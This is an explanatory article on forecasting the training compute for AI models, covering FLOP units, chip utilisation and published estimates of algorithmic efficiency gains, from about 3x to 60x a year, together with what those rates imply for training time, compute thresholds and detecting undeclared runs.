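# Forecasting the compute needed to train an AI system: efficiency trends, training time and detection windows

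## The question and the units

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers need less of it each year to reach a given level of ability, because they find better training methods and assemble better data. Forecasters measure how fast the requirement falls and project it forward. They can then divide the projected compute by a computer's speed to estimate how long a training run would take. That length matters to governments and others who want to detect undeclared runs, because a four-month run gives them more chances to notice it than a four-day one.

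In September 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model called DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 operations. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) uses that estimate as the starting point for a forecast. How much compute will a developer need two years later to train an equally capable model, how long will the training take on a given computer, and could anyone notice in time? The answers depend heavily on how fast the required compute falls, and published estimates range from a factor of about 3 per year to a factor of about 60. The answers also depend on units that people who write about AI often mix up.

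### Amounts and speeds

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that the computer stores in a form of scientific notation. FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a machine performs it.

What counts as one operation depends partly on convention. Netlib's *Terms*, a glossary from scientific computing, counts an addition as one operation, a division as four and a logarithm as eight. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplications followed by additions. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, counts each such pair as two FLOP, as chip makers do. Epoch doesn't adjust for precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers.

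For a language model built on the transformer, the standard design, there is a short formula for the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those are counted in this calculation.

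The resulting number leaves out some of the compute used in development. Epoch's figure includes pre-training, the long first phase on a large body of text, and the training of any older model the developer built on. Epoch records later fine-tuning separately. Scher believes that post-training, the later phases that teach a model to follow instructions and to reason, added less than 10% for the vast majority of the models he studied, though he names xAI's Grok 4 as an exception. Such figures usually omit failed runs and preliminary experiments too. So 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP is roughly the compute needed to repeat the final run, and a developer starting from nothing will need more.

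People use the word "exaflop" for both an amount of computation and a speed, which often causes confusion. Byrne (2015), in *What Exactly Is a 'Flop,' Anyway?*, used it for a speed, 10^18 operations per second, when he explained an American plan for new supercomputers. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* divides training compute by 10^15 and calls the result "petaFLOPs", which makes the petaFLOP an amount. By the same rule, an exaFLOP would be 10^18 operations, however long they take.

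Both senses can appear in one calculation. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) estimates the compute used to train AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, from two graphics chips that ran for five and a half days. It uses "PF" both for the speed of each chip (1.58 × 10^-3 PF) and for the total amount of computation (500 PF). Readers of the online discussion *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* found a worse case, a chat message that compared the human brain with the training of the language model GPT-3 and gave both in "flops". The brain's number was almost certainly a speed and GPT-3's an amount. If so, and if the message's numbers are correct, the brain would do the same work in about 10 million seconds, or just under four months. The post recommends writing FLOP for amounts and FLOP/s for speeds.

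A unit that contains its own time period also removes the ambiguity. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

- one petaFLOP/s-day is 10^15 FLOP/s sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP;
- one exaFLOP/s-day is 10^18 FLOP/s sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP;
- one exaFLOP/s-year is 365 of those days, or about 3.15 × 10^25 FLOP.

AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes OpenAI's comparison of the petaFLOP/s-day with the kilowatt-hour, both of which multiply a rate by a time. OpenAI rounds the unit to 10^20 operations, about 16% too high but close enough for most purposes. DeepSeek's 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP is 44 exaFLOP/s-days, or a little over six weeks on a computer that sustains one exaFLOP/s.

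### Chips, peak speed and utilisation

"Sustains" is an important word there, because no large training run gets the speed that the chip maker advertises. Peak speed is what a chip could do if every part of it were busy all the time. In practice chips wait for data from memory or from one another, and some of the work does not divide evenly among them. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Epoch puts the typical range for large runs at 30 to 50%. An earlier guide, Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, collects reported cases from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, and gives the formula that connects the quantities:

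training compute = training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Epoch's database guide uses hardware and training time to estimate the compute for ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 chip-days on NVIDIA V100s. Each V100 has a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and the guide assumes 30% utilisation. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the estimate is 2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. When the operations can also be counted directly, the two methods often agree well. For AlexNet, OpenAI got 0.0058 petaFLOP/s-days from the hardware and 0.0054 from the count.

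Companies use many kinds of chip, so forecasters convert each fleet to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after NVIDIA's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, using 16-bit speed for chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the leading data centres of mid-2024 at 100,000 H100e and projected 1.4 million for xAI's Colossus 2 in 2026.

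Converting H100-equivalents back into FLOP/s depends on the number format and on whether the listed speed assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Epoch considers sparsity relevant only for running models, not for training them. NVIDIA's product page for the H100 lists 3,958 teraFLOP/s (a teraFLOP is 10^12 FLOP) for 8-bit numbers and 1,979 for 16-bit numbers, with an asterisk marking both as "with sparsity". Without it, the speeds are half as large, 1,979 for 8-bit and about 989 for 16-bit, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page. A forecaster who uses 1,979 for a 16-bit training run therefore overstates the computer's speed by a factor of two, and one who uses 3,958 overstates it by a factor of four.

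With the correct 16-bit figure and 40% utilisation, one H100 sustains about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. About 2,500 of them would sustain one exaFLOP/s and finish the DeepSeek run in 44 days. Meeting the same schedule would take about 3,400 chips at 30% utilisation and about 2,000 at 50%. A developer who could do all the work in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would need half as many.

### Efficiency factor and halving time

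Researchers use two measures of how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls. The efficiency factor, f, is the number the requirement is divided by each year. The halving time, h, is the number of months the requirement takes to halve.

If a capability needs C₀ today, it needs C₀ / f^t after t years. The requirement has halved when f^t = 2, which gives t = ln 2 / ln f years, and therefore

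h = 12 ln 2 / ln f months.

In the other direction, f = 2^(12/h). Some authors give orders of magnitude a year instead, which is the base-10 logarithm of f.

| Efficiency factor f | Orders of magnitude a year | Halving time h |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.48 | 7.6 months |
| 10× | 1.00 | 3.6 months |
| 20× | 1.30 | 2.8 months |
| 60× | 1.78 | 2.0 months |

The table is useful because the same result can look quite different as a halving time and as a yearly factor. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists a halving time of about 8 months, a factor of 4 a year and a factor of 3 a year. As halving times, these are about 8, 6 and 7½ months, which agree closely. At the fastest rates, halving times make large differences look small. Going from 20× to 60× a year shortens the halving time by only about three weeks, but after two years the compute requirements differ by a factor of nine.

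### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

"Algorithmic progress", the usual name for these efficiency gains, covers two quantities. The name is a little misleading, since much of the gain may come from better data. One of the quantities is catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. The DeepSeek question is about this kind of progress. A researcher can observe it fairly directly, given release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute.

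Frontier progress is the gain that better methods and data bring to the most capable models at a given compute budget. It is harder to measure because it requires a comparison with a model that nobody has trained, one that uses today's compute but the methods of some years ago. The common workaround is to train a series of smaller models with the old methods and extrapolate.

Forecasters express frontier progress in effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency. If new methods are three times as efficient as old ones, a 10^25 FLOP training run that uses them has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP relative to the old methods. A developer can use the gain to train an equally capable model with a third of the compute or a better model with the same compute.

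This equivalence fails for distillation, the practice of training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its larger teacher, BERT, for about 3% of the compute. Such comparisons usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Counted this way, the gain is more than thirtyfold, but it only helps developers catch up with existing models, because distilling from the best one does not produce a better one.

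For this reason, catch-up may well be faster than frontier progress. Followers can also train on data that stronger models generate, and they know from the start that the goal is achievable. But Scher points out that if extra compute brings diminishing returns at the frontier, a better method there may be equivalent to a very large amount of compute. A forecaster therefore can't simply substitute one rate for the other. If a catch-up rate depends heavily on distillation, a secret project without access to a stronger model's outputs should not expect the full saving.

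### Faster chips are a separate gain

Neither kind of progress includes improvements in hardware. A better method reduces the FLOP a run needs, while a faster chip performs the same FLOP in less time and a cheaper chip performs them for less money. Hernandez and Brown (2020) observe in OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* that gains from better methods and gains from better hardware multiply.

Training time is the work divided by the computer's speed, so gains in efficiency and speed multiply. In the DeepSeek example, the run takes 44 days at one exaFLOP/s. If methods become three times as efficient, an equal model needs 1.27 × 10^24 FLOP and the run takes 14.7 days. If methods stay the same but the developer gets a computer twice as fast, the run takes 22 days. With both changes, the time is 1.27 × 10^24 FLOP divided by 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is 7.3 days, a sixth of the original.

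When two trends both shorten training time, the reciprocals of their halving times add. If the required compute halves every 7.6 months and the available speed doubles every 12, the training time halves every 4.6 months. Falling prices also combine several trends, since they reflect cheaper hardware and competition between sellers as well as better methods, so the rate at which prices fall is not a direct measure of efficiency gains.

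### Who uses these forecasts

People who forecast AI progress need the efficiency rate because it determines how soon a given amount of hardware will be enough for a given capability. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which estimates when transformative AI might arrive, takes the rate as an explicit input. Changing the assumed rate can move a forecast by years. Ho recalls that the original median date of around 2050 in Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" model may have been more than a decade too late because she had assumed too little software progress.

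The same rate affects compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a developer takes on extra duties. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, is the first model in Epoch AI's dataset above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI projects around 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, so a fixed threshold would cover more and more models. At the same time, capabilities that once required a training run above the threshold become achievable below it. If the compute needed falls 10× a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 a year from now.

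For designers of international agreements, the speed of the hardware matters as much as the total compute. A limit on FLOP restricts the size of a training run, while a limit on FLOP/s restricts how quickly anyone could complete a forbidden one. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated both quantities for developing 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He concluded that compute caps alone would probably not slow such innovation dramatically, so an agreement with a fixed cap would still have to account for the falling amount of compute needed to reach a given capability.

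## Measuring the trend on a fixed task

The oldest way to measure how fast training gets cheaper is to hold the task constant and record how the compute falls. It takes three steps:

1. Choose a task and a level of performance that some model has already reached.
2. For each date, find the training run that had reached that level with the least compute so far.
3. Plot the logarithm of that compute against the date and fit a straight line.

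On a log scale, a requirement that falls by the same factor every year becomes a straight line, which is why we take the logarithm. If log₂ of the compute falls by s a year, the halving time is 12/s months and the efficiency factor is 2^s.

### AlexNet-level accuracy, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this method to image recognition. Their fixed level was AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's top five guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of the test images. They trained newer networks, mostly from public re-implementations and with very little tuning, and noted when each first matched that accuracy. They calculated each network's training compute by multiplying the number of operations per training image by the 1.28 million images in the training set and by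 the number of passes through the set.

Six networks held the record in turn, according to the list that OpenAI published with the study:

| Network | Date | Compute (teraFLOP/s-days) | Saving relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 3.1 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 0.71 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 0.28 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 0.15 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 0.12 | 25× |
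| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 0.069 | 44× |

In FLOP, the requirement fell from about 2.7 × 10^17 to 6 × 10^15. The first figure, for AlexNet, is lower than OpenAI's earlier estimate of 5.4 teraFLOP/s-days, apparently because the newer count treats a multiplication and the addition that follows as one operation. That doesn't affect the savings as long as the same rule applies to every network. A line through the six points falls by 0.765 a year in log₂, so the requirement halves every 15.7 months (Hernandez and Brown report 16) and efficiency improves by about 1.7× a year. Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density every two years, would have brought a gain of 11× over the same period.

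Most of the reduction in compute came from models learning in fewer passes through the images. EfficientNet reached the target after 4 passes, compared with 90 for AlexNet, and each pass took about half as many operations. Each GoogLeNet pass took 2.6 times as many operations as an AlexNet pass, but GoogLeNet needed only 8 passes.

Details of the training procedure can change the result because the number of passes matters so much. Many networks first hit the target on the 31st pass, just after the standard schedule cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule, the measured efficiency often rose by a factor of two to four, although the final accuracy hardly changed. The starting point is also somewhat arbitrary. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the total saving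 would have been 30× instead of 44×. Over seven years, that would lengthen the halving time only from about 15 months to 17.

EfficientNet's figure of 0.069 teraFLOP/s-days covers only the final training run and leaves out the automated search its designers used to find the architecture.

### Other tasks and other thresholds

The same calculation gives much faster rates on other tasks. In translation from English to French, the transformer of 2017 matched Seq2Seq, a system from 2014, with 61 times less compute, a halving time of 6 months. Training Seq2Seq took 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP, and the transformer reached the same score about 20% of the way through a training run of 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP. The transformer also matched GNMT, a translation system from 2016, with 9 times less compute one year later, a halving time of 4 months. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, matched its predecessor AlphaGo Zero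 at Go with 8 times less compute about a year later.

OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 improved fastest. After two months, a second version reached the same skill with a fifth of the compute, a halving time of 25 days. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 15,000 in a year. But this was one company repeating its own project, and part of the original compute went to retraining as the game's publisher changed the rules about every two weeks. Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go and Dota results are in a different regime from results produced by a large research community over several years.

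Even without Dota, the yearly factor ranges from 1.7 for images to about 9 for translation, so a rate measured on one task is weak evidence about another. The tasks may also be unrepresentative, because all of them had attracted heavy investment and researchers already agreed that progress on them had been large.

The chosen level of performance can matter as much as the task. Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 17 months for the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a network from 2015, and were surprised how close this was to the AlexNet result. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found much more variation. They estimate a halving time of 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 5.4 months for 84% and 0.67 months for 88%, counting only the model's first guess. The last figure implies an efficiency gain of roughly 250,000× a year, which reflects the method of measurement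 more than actual progress. An old design can easily reach a low threshold with more compute, but it may need an almost unlimited amount to reach today's best performance, in which case nearly all of the improvement appears to come from better methods.

A fixed threshold also leaves out the progress that first made the capability possible, because the record starts with the first model to reach the threshold. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, a game-playing program from 2013, to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 or more times the compute AlphaGo used. They therefore think 44× may seriously underestimate progress on images. This omission matters little for catch-up forecasts, because someone who wants to match an existing model starts after the breakthrough.

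People now run fixed-task measurements on language models too. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small model to a set level of performance on eight H100s as quickly as they can. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) values contests like this because their long records give some idea of how much human effort each gain took. But the contest measures time, so a trick that raises utilisation counts as much as one that saves FLOP. The model is also tiny, and the online analysis *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* cautions that the contest misses scale-dependent improvements and rewards tricks specific to the benchmark.

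### A scaling law with a time term

Using a single threshold wastes most of the available data, because only models that land close to it count. The alternative is to fit one equation to all the models. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for image models published over about a decade and estimated a halving time of 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) then adapted the approach to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

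Their starting point is a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Ho and colleagues let both sources of error shrink over time. In slightly simplified notation, their augmented law is

L = E + A·e^(−pt) / N^a + B·e^(−qt) / D^b

where L is the loss and

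- N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the number of years since a reference date;
- E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become, because text is never fully predictable;
- A and B set the size of the errors that come from having too small a model and too little data;
- a and b determine how quickly those errors shrink as N and D grow;
- p and q determine how quickly they shrink each year when N and D stay the same.

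Only p and q represent progress in methods and data. When both are zero, the equation reduces to the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022.

The halving time follows from asking how much larger an old model would have to be to match a new one. After t years, a model with N parameters has the same size-related error as an old model with N·e^(pt/a) parameters. This "effective" size doubles when pt/a = ln 2, which takes (a/p) ln 2 years. By the same argument, effective data doubles every (b/q) ln 2 years. Training compute is about 6ND, so the two growth rates add:

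halving time = 12 ln 2 / (p/a + q/b) months.

The central values in the 2024 preprint are a = 0.068, p = 0.004, b = 0.040 and q = 0.036. So p/a is 0.06, q/b is 0.90, and the halving time is 8.32 / 0.96, or about 8.7 months. Almost all of the measured gain comes from the data term, which means newer models perform as if they had trained on much more text.

That doesn't show that better use of data was the cause. The separate estimates of p and q are so uncertain that either could be zero. A higher estimate of one goes with a lower estimate of the other, so only the combined rate is reasonably well determined. For images, Erdil and Besiroglu found the opposite pattern, with most of the gain in compute efficiency and no clear gain in data efficiency. But their equation has compute where the language equation has model size, so the two splits are hard to compare.

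### Results for language models

Ho and colleagues collected results for over 400 models on WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, two benchmarks made from Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. About 231 of these models, from 2012 to 2023, had all the data needed to fit the equation. The main fit uses at most three models from any one paper, so that a few large studies don't dominate the result. To choose the form of the equation, the team compared about 90 variants by how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit.

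They concluded that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14. That is 2.8× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 5.3×. These are the numbers in the preprint. When Ho and colleagues published the paper at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024, they kept the 8 months but gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22. The detailed estimates changed too:

| Fit | Halving time | Interval | Central factor a year |
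|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred equation | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 (95%) | 2.7× |
| Preprint, ten best equations | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 (95%) | 2.9× |
| Conference paper, preferred equation | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) | 3.9× |
| Conference paper, all equations | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 (90%) | 3.0× |

The central estimates agree fairly well, but the wider intervals probably represent the uncertainty better, because they include uncertainty about the form of the equation. A halving time of 2 months is a 64× efficiency gain per year and one of 22 months is about 1.5×, so the published interval covers nearly the whole range in dispute. Ho and colleagues are themselves sceptical of the fast end, so the interval is not good support for the fastest estimates.

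As a check, they also applied the older threshold method to language models. In the preprint, the halving time was 14.9 months with Megatron-LM's performance as the threshold, 5.9 months with GPT-2's and 6.9 months with Gopher's. The fitted estimate of 8.4 months lies within that range, but the range again shows how much the result depends on the choice of threshold.

Larger models and datasets still account for most of the improvement in loss, 60 to 95%, and better methods for 5 to 40%. The team estimated these shares with Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Between a network from 2012 and GPT-3, for instance, larger models and datasets account for about 81% and better methods for about 19%. For images, Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 25 to 70% of the improvement to methods.

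Methods can improve quickly and still account for a small share of progress, because compute budgets grew even faster. Between 2014 and 2023, the fitted trend compounds to a saving of about 22,000×, while the compute used in large training runs grew about a millionfold. But the 22,000× figure is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues point out that no comparison in their data shows a saving of even 10,000×.

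### What the loss leaves out

The equation covers only pre-training. Fine-tuning, prompts that get a model to reason step by step, and programs that search through many candidate answers can all make a model much better at mathematics or coding without necessarily improving its predictions of Wikipedia text. *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, an online forecasting post, reports that Ho informally puts software's share of overall progress at about half, which is higher than the figures in his paper. The post's author believes, without being certain, that post-training is the main reason for the difference.

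Loss on a particular text can also improve for reasons that have little to do with general ability. In one re-implementation of a small GPT-3 model, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size cut perplexity (e^L, where L is the loss) on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change in the data had the same effect as nearly four years of progress. They expect this problem to affect only a small number of models in their dataset. The equation also can't separate better data from better methods of using it, so the 8-month estimate includes both and is too optimistic for a developer who can't get the better data.

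The form of the equation is a deeper problem. Newer models are usually larger as well as better designed, so it is hard to separate the effects of time and scale. The preferred equation also assumes that methods save the same proportion of parameters and data at every scale. Variants in which a and b change over time fit almost as well, and they imply that the saving depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) concludes from experiments that much of the measured gain does depend on scale.

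All of these rates are historical. Most of the language models in the study were trained with less than 10^22 FLOP, several hundred times less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and none is more recent than 2023. Newer work such as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses an estimate of capability instead of the loss. Data from 2023 onward give faster rates, up to Scher's 60× a year, so the 8-month result is at the slow end of the published range. Over the two years in the DeepSeek example, the compute requirement falls by a factor of 2.8 with a halving time of 16 months, 8 with a halving time of 8 months, and 3,600 at 60× a year.

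## Measuring the trend from the capabilities of recent models

Two recent models may both score near 100% on an old benchmark, or near zero on a very hard one, even though one is far more capable. Researchers who study models from 2023 onward therefore combine many benchmarks into a capability index. They then compare how much training compute developers needed at different dates to reach the same index value.

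A capability index also reflects the effect of post-training, which loss-based studies leave out. The compute figures, however, mostly cover only pre-training, so the measured gains include the benefit of post-training but little of the compute it used.

The simplest index is an average of benchmark scores. In late 2025, the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, was the average score on ten benchmarks. An average works only if every model has been tested on the same benchmarks, and few old models have been tested on the new ones.

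### One scale for many benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gets round this problem by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark along with the capability of each model. That makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests. The equation is

score = σ(α(C − D))

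where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and

- C is the capability of the model;
- D is the difficulty of the benchmark;
- α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The team fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using only models with at least four scores. Shifting or stretching the whole scale would not change any prediction, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On this scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has 1.60, which corresponds to a predicted score of 83% on WinoGrande. The capability of the best available models rose by about 0.55 units a year.

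One number can't describe a model completely. For example, Anthropic's Claude models do better than the fit predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Still, on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fit explains an average of 71% of the variation.

### Separating compute from methods

A second equation connects capability to training compute:

C = k ln F + b

Here F is the training compute in FLOP, k measures how much capability extra compute brings, and b stands for everything else, mainly the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year while k stays the same, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of

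f = e^(Δb/k).

Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share the same methods and data, so the Rosetta Stone paper uses three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. It fits a line to capability against ln F within each family, and the average slope is 0.168. Ten times the compute therefore adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units of capability, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

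With k fixed, they could calculate b for every model whose compute they knew. Among models that set a new capability record, leaving out those known to be distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. The efficiency factor is then e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. The uncertainty is large, mostly because the three families disagree about k:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Rise in b per year | Efficiency factor (95% interval) |
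|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7× to 50×) |

A smaller k raises the estimate in two ways. If compute contributes less, more of the observed improvement must come from b, and each unit of b also replaces more compute. The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it, so the full range of estimates runs from 1× to 50× a year.

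Other ways of estimating k give different answers from much the same data. Fitting one line through all models, regardless of method, gives k = 0.22 and only 2.7× a year (1.1× to 6.5×). The 2.7× figure is probably too low, because fitting a single line counts some of the gain from better design as a gain from compute. A regression on both compute and release date gives 20× a year (7× to 40×), but it can't separate the two effects reliably.

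The 6× figure describes the most capable models. When the team instead followed the models with the highest b at each date, the central estimate was 9× a year (3× to 40×). This estimate is arguably closer to the rate of catch-up progress, since a follower would want to copy the most efficient recipe even if it came from a less capable model. All of these estimates assume that k is constant over time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects this assumption because progress has helped large training runs more than small ones.

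### Looking for the same capability at lower compute

The team also tried a more direct method. They tracked the record for least training compute, as in the fixed-task studies, but did so within narrow bands of capability, each 0.3 units wide. They fitted a line to each band where at least three models qualified.

Ten bands had enough data, and their yearly factors were 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40, 300 and 400, with a median of 10. The bands overlap (one runs from 0.8 to 1.1 and the next from 0.9 to 1.2), so they often share models, and the ten results provide less information than ten independent measurements would. The team put this analysis in an appendix and called it quite unreliable.

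Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed with that ranking and made the direct method his main analysis in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (24 December 2025). He argues that it draws on more models than the 12 behind the estimate of k and needs fewer assumptions. He used the Artificial Analysis index for capability and Epoch's estimates for compute, keeping only those that Epoch rates "Confident" or "Likely". At each five-point step on the index, he took the models that scored at or above that level, identified those that set a new record for least compute, and fitted a line to them.

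| Index level | Models on the line | Period | Orders of magnitude a year | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 1.20 | 16× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 0.93 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 2.32 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 1.22 | 17× |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 1.22 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 4.48 | 30,000× |
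| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 0.32 | 2× |

The median over all twelve levels is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16×. Scher also calculated a weighted mean, using his judgement to give more weight to levels with more data and none to levels from 50 upward. That mean is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57×, which he rounds to 60×.

The weighted mean depends heavily on the estimate at level 45. Without it, the same weights give about 1.39 orders of magnitude a year, or 25×. The line at level 45 covers less than seven months, during which the fitted compute fell roughly 330-fold, equivalent to 30,000× over a full year. The rate at level 50 is only 2× a year, but it means very little because it comes from two models released five weeks apart, the second of which used about 7% less compute.

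The results also depend on which compute estimates count as reliable enough to include. Using only the "Confident" estimates lowers the weighted mean to 47× and the median to 13×. Including every estimate gives a weighted mean of 55× but raises the median to 70×, because xAI's Grok 4 enters the data and becomes the starting point for the top four levels. One of those levels then shows a fall of more than 10^16× a year. The median was less stable here than the weighted mean, although it is usually the safer choice when there are outliers.

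### Two checks on the fast rates

As a sanity check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens, with 10% added for post-training, puts its training compute at 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B exceeded its scores with 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, an elevenfold reduction. That reduction should take 7.1 months if the compute needed falls 57× a year, or 9.6 months if it falls 20× a year.

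The pair fits the fast rate well, but it is only one pair, and Scher picked it partly because both models were near the frontier of compute efficiency. The newer model also reasons at length before it answers, producing about 60 million tokens on the index's tests compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimates that running the tests cost roughly ten times as much for the newer model. Reasoning may not explain the whole gain, because the base models, which had not yet been trained to reason this way, were also very close to each other on a different set of benchmarks.

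For his other check, Scher removed one model at a time from each level's line, looked for other models that now qualified, and fitted the line again.

| Index level | Original factor | Lowest after removing one model | Highest after removing one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70× | 1.2× | 10 million× |
| 15 | 11× | 8× | 13× |
| 20 | 9× | 8× | 33× |
| 30 | 17× | 14× | 26× |
| 40 | 17× | 9× | 17,000× |
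| 45 | 30,000× | 3,300× | 210,000× |

The high ends are absurd, which is a good reason not to trust an average that includes them. The low ends are more informative. At every level with enough models for the test, except level 10, the rate stays at about 8× a year or more whichever model is removed. So the finding that the compute needed to reach these scores fell by much more than 3× a year doesn't depend on any single model. But removing one model at a time can't reveal a bias that affects all the recent models, and several of the objections to the analysis concern such a bias.

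### Inefficient starting points and noisy estimates

A commenter on Scher's post argued that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 drove the results. Many people believe the developers of these models used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If the first model to reach a capability level is inefficient, ordinary models that follow will look like a breakthrough. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet a week after Grok 3, and it reached the same level with far less compute by Epoch's estimate, but methods did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week.

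Scher reran the analysis without Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which lowered the weighted mean from 57× to 44× and gave a median of 16×. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but still thought the drop was large, especially since Grok 3 probably accounted for nearly all of it. The critic also suggested keeping separate rates for catching up with models like Grok and Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. This makes sense for forecasting, because someone who starts from an inefficient model will get a large saving almost at once and should not expect to repeat it every year.

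Ho gives an even clearer case in his guide for Epoch AI. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million.

Differences between developers can produce the same effect on a longer line. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developers differ by up to 61× in the compute they need for a given capability. Different companies may set the least-compute line at different times, so part of its fall may come from the gap between two companies rather than from a year's progress by either. A forecaster who uses the line implicitly assumes that the next developer will be about as efficient as the best one so far.

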